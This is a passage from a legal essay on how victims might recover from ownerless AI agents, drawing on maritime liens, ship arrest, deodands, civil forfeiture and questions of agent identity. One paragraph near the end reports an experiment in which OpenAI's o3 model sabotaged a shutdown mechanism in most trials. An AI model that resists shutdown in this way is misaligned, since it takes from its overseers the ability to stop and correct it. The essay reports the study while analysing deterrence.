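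The most direct rejection of the idea that a ship can be a defendant came in *The Indian Grace (No 2)*, which the House of Lords decided in October 1997. The *Indian Grace* was carrying munitions from Sweden to India when a fire broke out in one of its holds. According to *Republic of India v India Steamship Co Ltd* (1997), a note in Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter, the cargo owners sued the shipowners in India over part of the cargo, and later brought an in rem claim in England over all of it. A 1982 statute barred a second case between the same parties on the same cause of action, so the English claim could continue only if the defendant was the ship. The Lords ruled that the defendant was the shipowner and the claim was therefore barred.

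Harmer made a similar argument in 1851, when he said Bell should not be able to sue the owners in one court and the ship in another. He lost because the court treated the claim against the ship as separate. The *Indian Grace* ruling does not quite overturn that reasoning, because the cargo owners had only a statutory right of arrest. Tettenborn notes that Lord Steyn, who gave the leading judgment, deliberately left open whether the same rule applies to maritime liens. Australian judges have been less willing to follow him. In a 2006 case that Cremean discusses, Allsop J criticised Lord Steyn's reasoning at length and insisted that an in rem action is a claim against the ship, at least when it begins.

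British and American courts therefore disagree about whether the owner has to be liable, but in all of these collision cases they looked for a careless person. Even under the American rule, which is the most generous to claimants, the ship is liable for the negligence of whoever is lawfully in charge of it. The Supreme Court stated this rule in *The Barnstable* (1901) and said that the person in charge could be the owner or a charterer.

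If courts applied these rules to AI agents, the result would depend heavily on when the agent lost its principal. Suppose that the newsletter's deployer had carelessly removed a speed limit from the scraper, the scraper had damaged the firm's records that afternoon, and the deployer had died a week later. The deployer's carelessness would have given the firm a lien when the damage occurred, and the lien would have followed the newsletter to the heirs. In the actual example, the deployer died six years before the damage, so nobody was in charge when it occurred. The firm would therefore have no lien under *The Utopia*, which requires carelessness by the owner or the owner's employees at the time of the collision, and probably none under the American rule.

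The firm could argue that the deployer's original carelessness was still causing harm six years later. A sympathetic court might accept this, but the ship cases offer little support. A legislature could also create a lien that arises from the agent's own conduct, without proof that a person was at fault. That may be a sensible rule, but it goes further than these collision cases. Courts may have to settle a similar question for crewless ships.

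### Why courts arrest ships

These cases rest on two theories about what an arrest is for. Under the personification theory, which American courts have generally followed, the ship is the wrongdoer and the defendant, so the court can give judgment against it without having any power over its owner. Under the procedural theory, the real defendant is the owner, and the arrest is a way to make the owner come to court. Casemine, a legal database, traces this second theory to *The Dictator* (1892), which treated an in rem action as also in personam once the owners had appeared.

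The personification of ships may have begun as a tactic in a dispute between courts. According to Lord Steyn, the English common law courts issued orders to stop the Admiralty Court from hearing claims against people, but those orders did not cover claims against ships, so Admiralty lawyers had good reason to say that they were suing the ship. This complicates Leibo and colleagues' account that the law personified ships so that claimants would always have a defendant. Both accounts may be partly right, since Justice Swayne clearly cared about victims who would otherwise go unpaid.

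Personification is the more useful theory for the victim of an ownerless agent, because it lets the court sell the thing and pay the claimant without an owner. Under the procedural theory, arrest is meant to bring the owner to court, and here there would be none. A judge could still order a sale, but would first have to explain whose debt it would pay.

The procedural theory seems more promising when the owner is only hiding, because an owner who appears may have to pay the whole claim. However, that risk also gives the owner a reason to stay away. If we ignore the mortgage and any limit on liability, the owner of the $5 million ship would rather appear and pay a $4 million claim than lose the ship, but might do better to give it up if the claim were $8 million. A hidden owner of the newsletter would likewise be better off giving up the wallet. An arrest is therefore likely to draw out a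 hidden owner only when the property is worth more than the owner expects to pay, or when the owner has some other reason to want it back.

### The ship as an early corporation

Some American lawyers have found the idea of treating a ship as a person embarrassing. Judge Learned Hand called it "archaic", a survival from a time when people believed that objects had spirits. Anderson defends it on economic grounds, arguing that the maritime lien let a merchant ship work much like a modern corporation long before most businesses could incorporate.

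In the early nineteenth century, most people who went into business together formed a partnership. Each partner was liable for the firm's debts, and if one went bankrupt, that partner's personal creditors could force the sale of the firm's assets. Co-owners of a ship had a better arrangement. They could sell their shares freely, they voted in proportion to their investment, and they appointed a master to run the ship. Often they could lose no more than their stake in the ship. Anderson considers it especially important that the ship's creditors had first claim on the ship, ahead of the owners' personal creditors, which economists call entity shielding. A supplier in a distant port could therefore give the ship credit without investigating the finances of every investor back home.

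Ordinary security could not easily have served the same purpose. A lender with a mortgage normally ranks ahead of later lenders, so a ship that had already borrowed heavily would have struggled to get credit for urgent repairs. Maritime liens needed no registration, and a later one could rank equally with or ahead of an earlier one. This allowed the ship to keep taking on debts in its own name, as a company does. The corporation developed separately from the ship, and Anderson takes this as evidence that both were solving a real economic problem.

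The ranking of claims is the part of Anderson's argument most relevant to AI agents. A bank can charge more interest if it thinks a borrower is risky, but the owner of a ship lying at anchor cannot negotiate with every vessel that might hit it. Maritime law therefore ranks collision victims and crews ahead of most of the creditors who chose to deal with the ship. Corporate law gives accident victims no such general priority, though scholars have long argued that it should. If the newsletter owed money to its subscribers, its hosting companies and the firm whose website it scraped, there would be a good case for paying the firm first, because the firm, unlike the others, did not choose to deal with the newsletter.

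Anderson's comparison also shows how a ship differs from an abandoned agent. Ships were worth suing because investors had put a lot of capital into them, and those investors hired and dismissed the people in charge. Nobody has invested in the newsletter since its deployer died, and nobody can dismiss it. Anderson describes the merchant ship as autonomous by necessity, since it sailed beyond the reach of its owners' messages, but it carried a master with authority to act, and its owners expected it to return. The ship's legal personality was a tool for organising people's claims. Claimants could sue the ship in its own name, but it could not bring a lawsuit in that name.

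Shipowners now commonly set up a separate company for each vessel. Anderson thinks this confirms that the old rules met a real need, because businesses use modern companies to reproduce them. The practice could equally suggest that the lien has lost much of its purpose as a way of organising a business.

### The case for abolishing the lien

Tettenborn believes England should abolish the maritime lien and leave claimants with their statutory rights of arrest. His main complaint is that the lien is secret. Someone who buys a ship in good faith can lose it because of a collision that happened under a previous owner, even though they had no way of discovering the claim. Lenders face a similar risk, which they have to insure against or build into their charges. The list of protected claims is also hard to justify. For example, it includes claims by collision victims but not by people injured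 on board through the crew's carelessness, and claims for wages but not for severance pay.

Tettenborn also argues that few claimants still need a lien. Bottomry loans have disappeared. Large professional companies do most salvage work and can check a ship's finances and negotiate terms in advance. Insurers pay for most collisions, and most of the claimants are insured too, so in practice the lien often gives one insurer an advantage over another party's bank. Seafarers have the strongest case for special treatment, but they have other protection. The Maritime Labour Convention, which covers more than 96% of the world's shipping by tonnage, requires shipowners to arrange financial security that will pay an abandoned crew up to four months' wages. Tettenborn suggests that if this is not enough, Parliament could simply rank wages ahead of mortgages.

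The earlier example shows how much this would cost a collision victim when there is no insurance. Suppose Parliament abolished the lien but gave wages priority. Of the $5 million, $0.2 million would cover the cost of the sale, $0.3 million would go to the crew and $3 million to the bank. The owners of the other vessel would get the remaining $1.5 million, whether they had lost $4 million or $8 million. With the lien, they would have received $4 million for the smaller loss or $4.5 million for the larger one. Tettenborn accepts that some victims would lose out, but thinks such cases are too rare to justify keeping the lien.

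That is a reasonable judgement about shipping, where most owners are insured and UK rules require ships entering British ports to carry cover for collisions. It is less convincing for ownerless agents, because there is normally no insurer and nobody to sue, which is rare in shipping. The statutory right that Tettenborn would keep depends on a person being liable, so it would not help the newsletter's victim.

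His objection to secrecy is harder to dismiss. A buyer can inspect a ship's hull for signs of a collision, and a ship can injure only what it physically reaches. An agent might have damaged hundreds of websites without leaving a trace that a buyer could see. If each victim had a secret lien, nobody could safely buy the agent or lend to it. A public register of claims would reduce this problem, but a victim could use it only after identifying the agent responsible.

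## Deodands and civil forfeiture

A maritime lien benefits a ship's victims, but English and American law have also let the state take a thing because it caused a death or played a part in an offence. Under the law of deodands, which England abolished in 1846, an object or animal that had killed someone was forfeit to the Crown. Civil forfeiture, which is still common in the United States, lets the state take property linked to an offence without convicting the owner. Neither depends on the owner having been careless, so in that respect both suit an ownerless agent better than the collision cases do. But the state usually keeps the proceeds, and the victim may get nothing.

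### How a jury valued a death

After a sudden death in medieval England, the coroner assembled a jury to decide what had happened. If the jurors concluded that an animal or a movable object had caused the death, they could name it a deodand and value it. Kirton-Darling's *Searching for pigeons in the belfry* describes how William Bonefaunt fell drunk and naked from the top of a London staircase in the thirteenth century. The jury valued the stair at six pence, and one of the sheriffs had to account for the money.

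Judges and legal writers tried to set rules for deodands, for example by stressing that the thing should have been moving, but juries did not feel bound by them. When the seaman Elyas Ide fell from a mast, the jury blamed his drunkenness and a rope. It found that nothing else on the ship had been moving, so the deodand was the rope, worth ten shillings, and not the whole vessel. In 1272 William le Cupere climbed into a church belfry to look for two pigeons and fell through an opening. The jury named the ladder he had climbed as the deodand, although he had not fallen from it. A local prior also had to pay a fine for taking the ladder without permission, and Kirton-Darling suspects that the jury was informally punishing the prior for the death.

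The value of a deodand therefore depended little on the size of the loss. The ladder, like the stair, was worth six pence. The law also applied only to deaths, so a jury could not have named a deodand for the newsletter's damage to the firm's records.

In theory the Crown sold the thing and gave the money to the poor to appease God's wrath, according to a definition in *Religious Reformation and the Law of Unnatural Death in England*. In practice the Crown had often granted its right to a local landowner or institution, and many owners seem to have paid the jury's valuation and kept the object. Some of the money reached bereaved families, though no family could insist on being paid. In London in 1825, one widow received £50 for a coach and horses that had run over her husband. Another received £10 for the cask of ginger her husband had been carrying when he fell down a hole. By threatening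 to declare a deodand, a jury in 1833 apparently persuaded a shipowner to support a widow.

### The railways and abolition

Railways made deodands expensive because, under an old rule, everything whose movement contributed to a death was forfeit, which could mean an entire train. In 1840, awards rose from £500 to £800 and then £2,000.

On Christmas Eve 1841, a Great Western train ran into a landslide at Sonning, west of London. The company had put its third-class passengers close to the engine, and the heavy goods behind them crushed their coaches. Nine people died. The jury blamed the company and imposed a deodand of £1,000, despite the coroner's reluctance. *The Times* reported that the friends of each victim would receive £100, and some of these friends petitioned the local lord of the manor, a Mr Palmer. He replied in the newspaper that the money might not be his to give. According to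 Kirton-Darling, the company's accounts show no apparent payment to Palmer, though the company did pay hospital bills for the injured.

The higher courts struck down several of the large awards on technical grounds. Thomas Wakley, a coroner and Member of Parliament, told the House of Commons about a £2,000 deodand against a railway that had kept on an employee with a record of serious misconduct. Wakley had checked with the Attorney-General that the award would survive a challenge, but the Court of Queen's Bench threw it out. Lord Campbell complained instead that a passenger who lost a leg could sue the railway for negligence, but if the passenger died, the claim ended and the family got nothing.

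Hansard's *House Of Commons* record shows that members passed two bills on the same day, one to abolish deodands and one to compensate families. The first, reproduced in Western Australian Legislation's *Deodands abolition (1846) (Imp)*, ended all such forfeitures from 1 September 1846. The second, the Fatal Accidents Act, let relatives claim damages from whoever had wrongfully caused the death.

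This exchange is evidence against using claims on things when there is a solvent person to sue. Damages under the new Act depended on the family's loss, whereas the size of a deodand had depended on the object's value and the jury's mood. But many families did badly under the Act. They had to prove negligence and financial loss in an expensive court case, and judges held that workers had accepted the dangers of their jobs. Stuart Wortley, an MP, had warned that the deodand, despite its faults, was cheap and quick for the poor, and that families might end up suing a railway employee with no money. Kirton-Darling thinks he turned out to be right.

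If an ownerless agent caused a death, the reform would not help the family, who would have a claim under the Act but nobody to sue. Abolition is therefore a good reason to prefer claims against people, but a weak reason to refuse a claim against a thing when no person can be sued.

### From pirate ships to borrowed cars

The deodand never became part of American law, but the colonies, and later the states and Congress, passed statutes to forfeit ships and goods used in customs offences. In 1819 Congress extended forfeiture to piracy, with an Act that let courts condemn any ship from which someone had committed a "piratical aggression" and share the proceeds between the United States and the captors.

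In *The Palmyra* (1827), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government could seek forfeiture of a ship without first convicting anyone. An American warship had captured the *Palmyra*, a privately owned warship sailing under a Spanish commission, whose crew had plundered two other vessels. The claimants argued that the court could not condemn the ship until the crew had been found guilty. Justice Story replied that a felon lost his goods as a consequence of his conviction, but under statutes like the one in this case the offence attached "primarily to the thing". The judges disagreed about whether the facts justified forfeiture, so the lower court's order to return the ship stood. But they cancelled an award of more than $10,000 in damages to the claimants, because the American captain had good reason to be suspicious. If the same principle applied to AI agents, the death of a deployer would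 not prevent forfeiture.

In *United States v. Brig Malek Adhel* (1844), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture of a ship whose owners were known and innocent. The ship had left New York in 1840 on an ordinary trading voyage, during which its captain, Joseph Nunez, fired at passing vessels and made a Portuguese captain pay $20 for the shot fired at him. The government accepted that the owners had neither planned nor authorised any of this. Justice Story considered forfeiting the ship the only adequate way to suppress such conduct. The owners kept the cargo, which the Act did not mention.

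Story also distinguished forfeiture from the claims behind a maritime lien. For most wrongs at sea, the rule was to compensate the victim in full, through a claim against the ship or a person. Confiscation was for exceptionally violent or wanton behaviour. The 1819 Act provided nothing for the Portuguese captain.

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) takes a narrower view of such cases, arguing that a modern in rem case is a device for dealing with absent or unknown owners and does not make the thing itself responsible. This explains the paper's example, an 1828 case against 422 casks of wine, better than it explains the *Malek Adhel*, whose owners were in court. But the paper is right that the ship did not become a legal person. Story quoted an earlier opinion by Chief Justice John Marshall, who conceded that "inanimate matter can commit no offence"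 and reasoned that a ship acts through its crew. An AI agent has no crew, so a court would have to decide whether the agent's own conduct could count.

In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co.* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court extended this line of cases to a leased yacht. Police in Puerto Rico had found marijuana on board and later seized the yacht, worth $19,800, without warning anyone. They notified the people who had leased it, nobody objected within 15 days, and the government kept it for official use. The leasing company learned of the seizure when it tried to repossess the yacht over unpaid rent. The Court upheld the forfeiture, reasoning that it would prevent further illegal use and encourage leasing companies to be more careful. It also allowed the seizure without warning, because an owner who knew the police were coming could have moved or hidden the yacht. Justice Brennan suggested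 that the result might be different for an owner who had done everything reasonable to prevent the offence.

In *Austin v. United States* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court limited how much the government can take through civil forfeiture. Richard Austin had pleaded guilty to a drug offence in South Dakota after taking two grams of cocaine from his mobile home to his body shop to sell. The federal government then brought a case against both properties. The Court ruled that this kind of forfeiture is partly a punishment, so it must comply with the constitutional ban on excessive fines. It left lower courts to work out how much is excessive.

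Innocent owners still had little constitutional protection, as the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996) showed. Tina Bennis lost her share of the family car after her husband used it to have sex with a prostitute. The Michigan courts assumed that she knew nothing about it, and the Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture 5–4. Even the U.S. Department of Justice, which sided with Michigan, accepted in its brief that the Constitution bars a punitive forfeiture if the owner took all reasonable steps to prevent the crime, though it argued that Bennis had not shown that she took such steps.

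Congress gave owners more protection in 2000. Under most federal forfeiture laws, the government must now show that its case is more likely true than not. Owners can keep their property if they prove that they did not know about the offence, or that they did what they reasonably could to stop it once they found out. But owners may wait a long time to use this defence. In *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), two women had lent their cars to other people, and police in Alabama seized the cars after finding drugs in them. Both women got their cars back, but only after more than a year. They argued that the Constitution entitled them to an early hearing on whether the police could keep the cars while the forfeiture cases were pending. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the Constitution requires a timely forfeiture hearing but not a separate preliminary one.

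Forfeiture can also reach ships whose real owners are hiding. On 10 December 2025, US forces seized the oil tanker *Skipper* off Venezuela under a warrant from a federal magistrate judge. The US Treasury had sanctioned the ship three years earlier, when it was called *Adisa*, saying it was part of a network that moved oil for Iran's Revolutionary Guards and Hezbollah. The warrant relied on a civil forfeiture law that covers the assets of terrorist organisations. A warrant only allows the government to take and hold a ship. To keep the ship, the government must bring a forfeiture case, and a hidden owner who wants to contest that case has to come forward. Large ships have permanent identification numbers, so a change of name does little to disguise them, but an AI agent may have no comparable identifier.

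### Forfeiting an ownerless agent

The main criticism of civil forfeiture, as Mulligan notes in *Revenge against Robots* (2018), is that it takes property from innocent people. This criticism is much weaker if the property belongs to nobody, but an agent with no controlling principal may still have a legal owner. The newsletter's heirs might own its wallet without having heard of it. If the government tried to forfeit the $3,000, an heir could keep the money by proving that they knew nothing about the scraper. That defence would have helped Tina Bennis, but here it would benefit someone who had not known they owned the money, while the firm went unpaid.

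The government would also have to identify an offence. *The Palmyra* removed the need for a conviction, but the crew in that case had plundered two ships. The newsletter only sent too many requests to a website, and the intention that hacking laws require would be hard to find in a dead deployer or a piece of software. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Sarch and Abbott, 2019) explores making AI systems directly liable under criminal law when no person behind the harm can be identified. This could supply the missing offence, but courts would first need a test for what an AI system intended. A legislature could avoid the difficulty by allowing forfeiture for specified kinds of damage, regardless of intent.

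Proof is a more serious problem. The leasing company lost its yacht partly because nobody objected within 15 days. If an agent has no owner, we should expect nobody to object. Nobody would check whether the newsletter's scraper had really corrupted the records, or whether the wallet belonged to that agent. The constitutional limit on excessive fines would also be of little use with nobody to invoke it. A court could appoint a lawyer to argue the other side, but the lawyer might cost more than the $3,000 at stake.

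Forfeiture also gives officials a reason to pursue rich agents instead of harmful ones. Suppose a second ownerless agent holds $3 million and has broken a minor reporting rule. A public agency that keeps what it seizes through forfeiture would gain far more by pursuing that agent than by pursuing the newsletter. Mulligan cites a 2014 *New York Times* report on police departments that used wish lists when deciding what to seize. In *Calero-Toledo*, the Supreme Court was reassured that public officials, not self-interested private parties, had decided to take the yacht, but the same government then kept it for its own use.

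Finally, the firm would have no right to the money. US law allows the Attorney General to pass forfeited property on to victims, but payment is discretionary, as it was for the widows who received deodands. It would be easy to require the government to pay victims first. Forfeiture would then resemble a maritime lien that public officials enforce for the victim. This may be the most useful form of forfeiture for ownerless agents, because a small firm could hardly afford to trace a wallet itself. It would also remove much of the government's incentive to chase rich agents.

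Forfeiture could be worthwhile even without compensation if it stopped the agent from doing more harm, which was one of the Court's reasons in *Calero-Toledo*. Taking the newsletter's savings might not stop it, because its subscriptions cover its costs and it could keep running with an empty wallet as long as its payments arrived before its bills. The government would also have to cut off its income or its server. The Court's other reason, that forfeiture would make owners take more care, does not apply to an agent whose deployer is dead.

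### Punishing the machine

Some writers think there is a reason to act against a machine even if nobody is paid or deterred. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, points out that people want someone to blame when they are hurt, and that robots may cause harm for which nobody is a suitable target. Mulligan proposes to satisfy this desire by punishing the robot.

Mulligan asks the reader to imagine a society in which a charity compensates every accident victim promptly and in full. A pedestrian hit by a car would lose no money, but might still resent the driver, who walked away. Mulligan argues that the pedestrian lacks satisfaction, by which she means the restoration of the victim's standing in relation to the wrongdoer. Revenge, apologies and public judgments are all ways of getting it.

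Mulligan next argues that a robot can be the right target. She describes a gardening robot that learns from experience and starts breaking windows instead of pruning bushes. No other robot of the same model does this, and its programmers cannot explain it. She concludes that the robot itself is the legally relevant cause of the damage, just as a dog is when it bites someone, and that blaming it is therefore not a mistake about what robots are. She also thinks this makes taking a robot easier to justify than ordinary civil forfeiture of something like a car, which is only a criminal's tool.

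One objection to punishing robots is that they are not morally responsible for anything. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* traces the fullest version to Robert Sparrow, who argued in 2007 that nobody could properly be punished for what an autonomous weapon did. Mulligan answers with a dilemma. If free will only means acting as one intends without outside force, robots have about as much of it as people do and deserve the same consequences. If robots are more like rocks, they deserve nothing in particular, and punishing them does them no wrong.

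This is a good answer to the worry that punishment would be unfair to the robot, but it does not show that punishment would achieve anything. Peter Asaro, whom Mulligan quotes, doubts that kicking a robot could serve retribution, reform or deterrence. She replies that her aim is instead to satisfy the victim, but the evidence she cites on whether this works is not encouraging. One study found that revenge satisfied people when the offender understood the reason for their punishment, and Mulligan accepts that a robot may be unable to understand this in a way people would recognise. Another found that taking revenge can keep people dwelling on the offence. Both studies were about people punishing other people, so they provide little direct support for punishing machines.

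Mulligan would have a court or another authority publicly recognise that the robot did wrong. But if recognition is what satisfies victims, a court could provide it without destroying anything. She notes that courts sometimes award a token sum to show that a defendant was in the wrong. A judge could similarly publish a finding that the newsletter's scraper had corrupted the firm's records. The finding might also be useful to others, such as an insurer or a customer who had blamed the firm.

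History is also a doubtful guide. Wilson (2024), in *Governing “Things”*, considers the desire for revenge a deep part of human nature and describes a French court that had a pig hanged in 1494 for killing a child, but still calls trials of animals and objects absurd. Deodands may be different. Kirton-Darling points out that an inquest did not put the object on trial, and that it is unclear whether jurors thought of it as evil. Jurors often seem to have been more interested in punishing a careless owner or helping a widow, and they could do either without believing that the object was guilty.

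The retributive argument is probably strongest when a machine that the victim can see has killed or badly injured someone. Mulligan thinks the most satisfying remedy might be to hand the robot over to its victim, who could use it or smash it with a baseball bat. The newsletter's victim is a business. It would presumably want the scraper stopped but has little to gain from smashing the server, which belongs to the hosting company.

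## What the thing is when the defendant is software

The third premise of the argument from ships is that an AI agent is a definite thing that a court can seize. A ship is, because it has a name, a register entry and a location, and the vessel that caused a collision is the same one that a court can detain and sell. The newsletter consists of files, accounts and a running program, mostly on other people's computers, and it is not obvious which of these a court should arrest. Courts have already had trouble with physical machines that only partly resemble ships.

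### The robot under the tarpaulin

In January 2020 a court officer in Welshpool, Western Australia, drew back part of a tarpaulin and attached an arrest warrant to a Seaeye Leopard, an underwater robot just over two metres long that pilots aboard a ship steered through a cable. The Federal Court of Australia's *Guardian Offshore AU Pty Ltd v Saab Seaeye Leopard 1702* (2020) explains how the robot was misidentified. Guardian Offshore had a maritime claim against a diving company that used two robots of this model. Guardian's court papers called both "1702", but the one in Welshpool was number 1704, and the marking that showed this was still under the tarpaulin. Number 1702 had worked from Guardian's ship and had since gone to West Africa.

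The other side argued that the officer had arrested the wrong machine. Justice Colvin disagreed, because Guardian had meant to proceed against both robots and had only got a name wrong. Australian law lets a claimant arrest a surrogate, a second ship owned by the person liable for the claim. But number 1704 could not serve as a surrogate, because it belonged to a separate company with the same director, which leased it to the diving company.

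Guardian would have lost even if it had met the ownership requirement, because Colvin ruled that a Seaeye Leopard is not a ship. The Australian statute defines a ship as a vessel "used or constructed for use in navigation by water". Water flowed through the robot's frame, and the robot would have sunk if it had come loose from its cable. A winch lowered it to its working depth, where it could move at most 150 metres from its launching frame. It travelled between sites as cargo and was not registered as a ship. Colvin also considered why courts have the power to arrest ships. One reason is that a ship can sail out of the court's reach, but the robot could not leave Australia under its own power. He set aside the arrest and ordered Guardian to pay the costs.

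Other courts have been more flexible about what counts as a ship. In 2002 a Canadian court refused to release a similar machine that harvested trees from a flooded reservoir, although the Canadian definition was broader and the court needed only a slight possibility that the machine was a ship. The law firm Holding Redlich reports that in *The Eco Spark* a Singapore judge later considered Colvin's decision but still allowed the arrest of a floating structure on retractable legs. The judge was persuaded that the structure was not permanently stationary. According to *Of ships and sea rovers* (2020), a comment from the shipping law institute IISTL, British courts might well follow Colvin because the British definition is very similar to the Australian one.

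Colvin's point about escape would favour the newsletter's victim. Software can leave a country faster than any ship, so the reason for allowing arrest applies to it even more strongly. But Colvin used that reason to interpret the word "vessel", which cannot plausibly include a program on a server. If a two-metre underwater machine falls outside the law of ship arrest, a claim against an AI agent will need its own statute.

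### Ships without crews

Guardian's claim failed for reasons other than the robot's lack of a crew. Colvin discussed an Irish decision that treated a dredger as a ship although it had no engine or rudder and normally had no crew. A cargo ship that sails itself should therefore still be a ship, but arresting it may be awkward.

The two main treaties on ship arrest, from 1952 and 1999, assume that somebody is on board. Batini (2025), in *Arrest of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, notes that a claimant usually serves the court papers on the ship's master or agent, and that a fully autonomous ship has no master. The claimant could instead serve them on the remote operations centre that supervises the ship from land, but the centre may be in another country, and courts or legislatures would probably have to approve the change. Officers who board the ship may also find its controls locked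 or encrypted. Batini suggests that states could require operators to program their ships to obey an arrest order automatically. In July 2025 these were only proposals, and Batini expected courts to reason by analogy until somebody adopted them.

The wider rules were also unfinished. *Contractual and tortious maritime liability regimes and the introduction of autonomous vessels* (Carey, 2023) describes four degrees of autonomy set out by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. They run from ships with some automated processes and a crew ready to take over, through remotely controlled ships with and without seafarers on board, to ships that make their own decisions. The IMO meant these categories to guide debate, and in March 2023 it was starting work on a voluntary code. By then the *Mayflower*, a crewless research ship, had crossed the Atlantic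 using software that assessed the risk of collision and chose how to avoid it.

Liability for collisions still depended on fault. Carey reports that the maritime lawyer Barış Soyer argues for strict liability for autonomous ships, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. Working out who was at fault would be slow and expensive when several companies had contributed to the software, and almost impossible if the software had learned to behave in a way its designers never intended. A similar rule would help the newsletter's victim. But even the most autonomous ship normally has an owner to pay the damages, and it always has a hull, so it is clear what to arrest.

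### The parts of an agent

The newsletter has at least six parts that a court might treat as the defendant. The first is its model weights, the numbers that an AI model learned in training and uses to produce its output. The second is an instance, which is one running copy of the system. The third is its memory and instructions, including the subscriber list, the saved articles and the scraper's settings. The others are its wallet, any computing it has paid for in advance, and credentials such as passwords and access tokens. If the law required agents to register, as Leibo and colleagues propose, it would also have a registration.

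| Part | Is it unique? | What did it do in the harm? | Could a court sell it? | Who else has an interest in it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No, if the model is public | Helped to produce the newsletter's decisions | Not if anyone can download them | The developer and every other user |
| Running instance | Yes, but it may end at the next restart | Sent the requests | Hardly | The hosting company, whose server runs it |
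| Memory and instructions | Only until someone copies them | Set no limit on the scraper's speed | Perhaps the subscriber list | The heirs and the subscribers |
| Wallet | Yes | Paid the bills | Yes, for $3,000 | Perhaps the heirs |
| Prepaid computing | Yes, as an account | Supplied the server | Only if the contract allows a transfer or refund | The hosting company |
| Credentials or registration | Yes, if the issuer keeps a register | Gave access to services | Only if the issuer allows a transfer | The issuer, which can usually cancel them |

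The instance is the best candidate for the wrongdoer, since it sent the requests that corrupted the firm's records. But nobody would buy it, and it may no longer exist by the time the firm gets to court. The fault was in the instructions, which anyone could correct in a minute. The wallet contains money but was used only to pay for the server. In a collision case, the hull does the damage and can also be sold to pay the claim, but in the newsletter the damage and the money come from different parts.

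Rented parts create a further difficulty. The newsletter might never have possessed any model weights, because many agents pay per use to send requests to a model on the developer's computers. If it had prepaid for a year of server time at $40 a month, it would have a right to $480 worth of service, but the hosting company would still own the machine. A claimant could take over this right only on the terms the newsletter had agreed to.

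A defender of the analogy could reply that a ship is also a collection of parts. An owner can replace the engine, the mast and eventually every plank, and the law still treats it as the same vessel because it keeps the same place in the register. A legislature could give each agent a number and treat everything listed under that number as one thing. That would work for agents whose deployers registered them and kept the list up to date, but the newsletter's deployer never registered it.

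### Which agent did it?

Before deciding which part of an agent to take, a court must know which agent caused the harm. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates how hard this could be with a story set in 2030. Someone lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends small open-source models to examine nearby networks. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. By then the small models have been shut down. According to the records, an agent with a particular version number approved one of the connections, but nobody admits to having run it.

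Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that the law would need. Thin identity connects an agent's act to a human being, similar to the requirement that banks know who their customers are. Courts need this connection to hold people liable. Thick identity separates one agent from another by grouping the programs that pursue the same stable set of goals, which courts need to do before they can hold the agents themselves liable.

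Thin identity would not get the newsletter's victim paid, because even a perfect record would lead only to a dead deployer. Arbel and colleagues recognise that some principals will be dead, insolvent or out of reach, but their main argument for thick identity applies even when the principal is rich and easy to find. They argue that penalties for people cannot prevent every harm, because agents make many decisions that nobody reviews, so the law should also give the agents themselves a reason to behave.

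They explain why the boundaries between agents must follow goals by imagining identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever Betty does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If instead each twin is happy as long as either of them succeeds, Anna might confess to Betty's wrongs, or give Betty her own money so that no court could take it. To deter the twins, the law would have to treat them as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

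It is difficult to tell whether AI systems are one agent or several. Whether two instances behave alike does not show whether they pursue the same goal. An agent may also acquire a new model, new instructions and new memories over several years, with no obvious point at which it becomes a different agent. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, run by AI systems, that would avoid the problem by giving those systems an incentive to sort themselves into groups with shared goals.

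This is a strong argument about deterrence, but a victim who only wants compensation needs to prove less. A court can sell a ship without finding that it had goals. The firm would need to show which program sent the damaging requests and which money belonged to that program's business, but not what the newsletter's goals were. The firm's website logs might contain the network address the requests came from. The hosting company could identify the account using that address, and the payments for the account might lead to the wallet.

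The evidence could still be insufficient. The hosting company may not have kept its logs, even after six years of automatic payments, and one wallet may pay for several agents. In the story set in 2030, the records don't show whose instructions the suspicious agent was following. For a simple agent like the newsletter, though, ordinary evidence might show whether the money is linked to the harm.

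### Copies, mergers and moved money

After causing harm, an AI agent could copy itself or merge with another agent, which a ship cannot do after a collision. The agent could also send its money elsewhere. A lien over it would need rules for all three events.

Suppose that after damaging the firm's records, the newsletter starts a copy of itself and gives it $1,500, half of its savings. The firm could collect at most $1,500 if the lien covered only the original, but the full $3,000 if it covered every copy. But the newsletter's code is free, so a stranger might also have copied it and put $5,000 of their own money into a new business. Taking that $5,000 would punish the stranger for damage done by a program they never ran. The fairest lien would probably follow the money the original handed over, whoever received it, and ignore whether the programs are alike.

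The Australian rule on surrogate ships would not let a claimant reach a copy of an ownerless agent, because the rule requires a common owner and the two copies have none.

Copying also weakens any deterrent. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. When the researchers told models that no other copy existed and they would never run again, those that already resisted shutdown did so more often. Arbel and colleagues infer from this that some models care about what happens to their copies. The models may instead have reacted to a more dramatic prompt. But if they do care, seizing one copy would matter less to an agent that had another running elsewhere.

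A merger raises the opposite problem, because it can harm innocent creditors. Suppose the newsletter merges with a local events agent that has $7,000 and owes its hosting company $6,000. The merged agent has $10,000. If the firm's lien covered all its money and ranked first, the firm would take the $10,000 towards its $40,000 loss, and the hosting company would get nothing because of damage that its customer had no part in. If the lien were limited to the $3,000 that the newsletter brought, the remaining $7,000 would be enough to pay the hosting company in full. Such a limit seems fair, and a public blockchain would show how much each wallet held on the day of the merger.

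In another case, the agent stays where it is and only the money moves. If the newsletter sent its $3,000 to a new wallet, a lien on the old wallet would be worthless, so the lien would have to attach to the coins. Vora (2026) explains in *Three Months On* that, in English law, the property is the unit of value that the network recognises, not the secret key or the database entry. Coins can be hard to follow, though. In *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown* (2024), an English court accepted that the digital currency Tether was property, but the claim failed, mainly because of difficulties in tracing the money.

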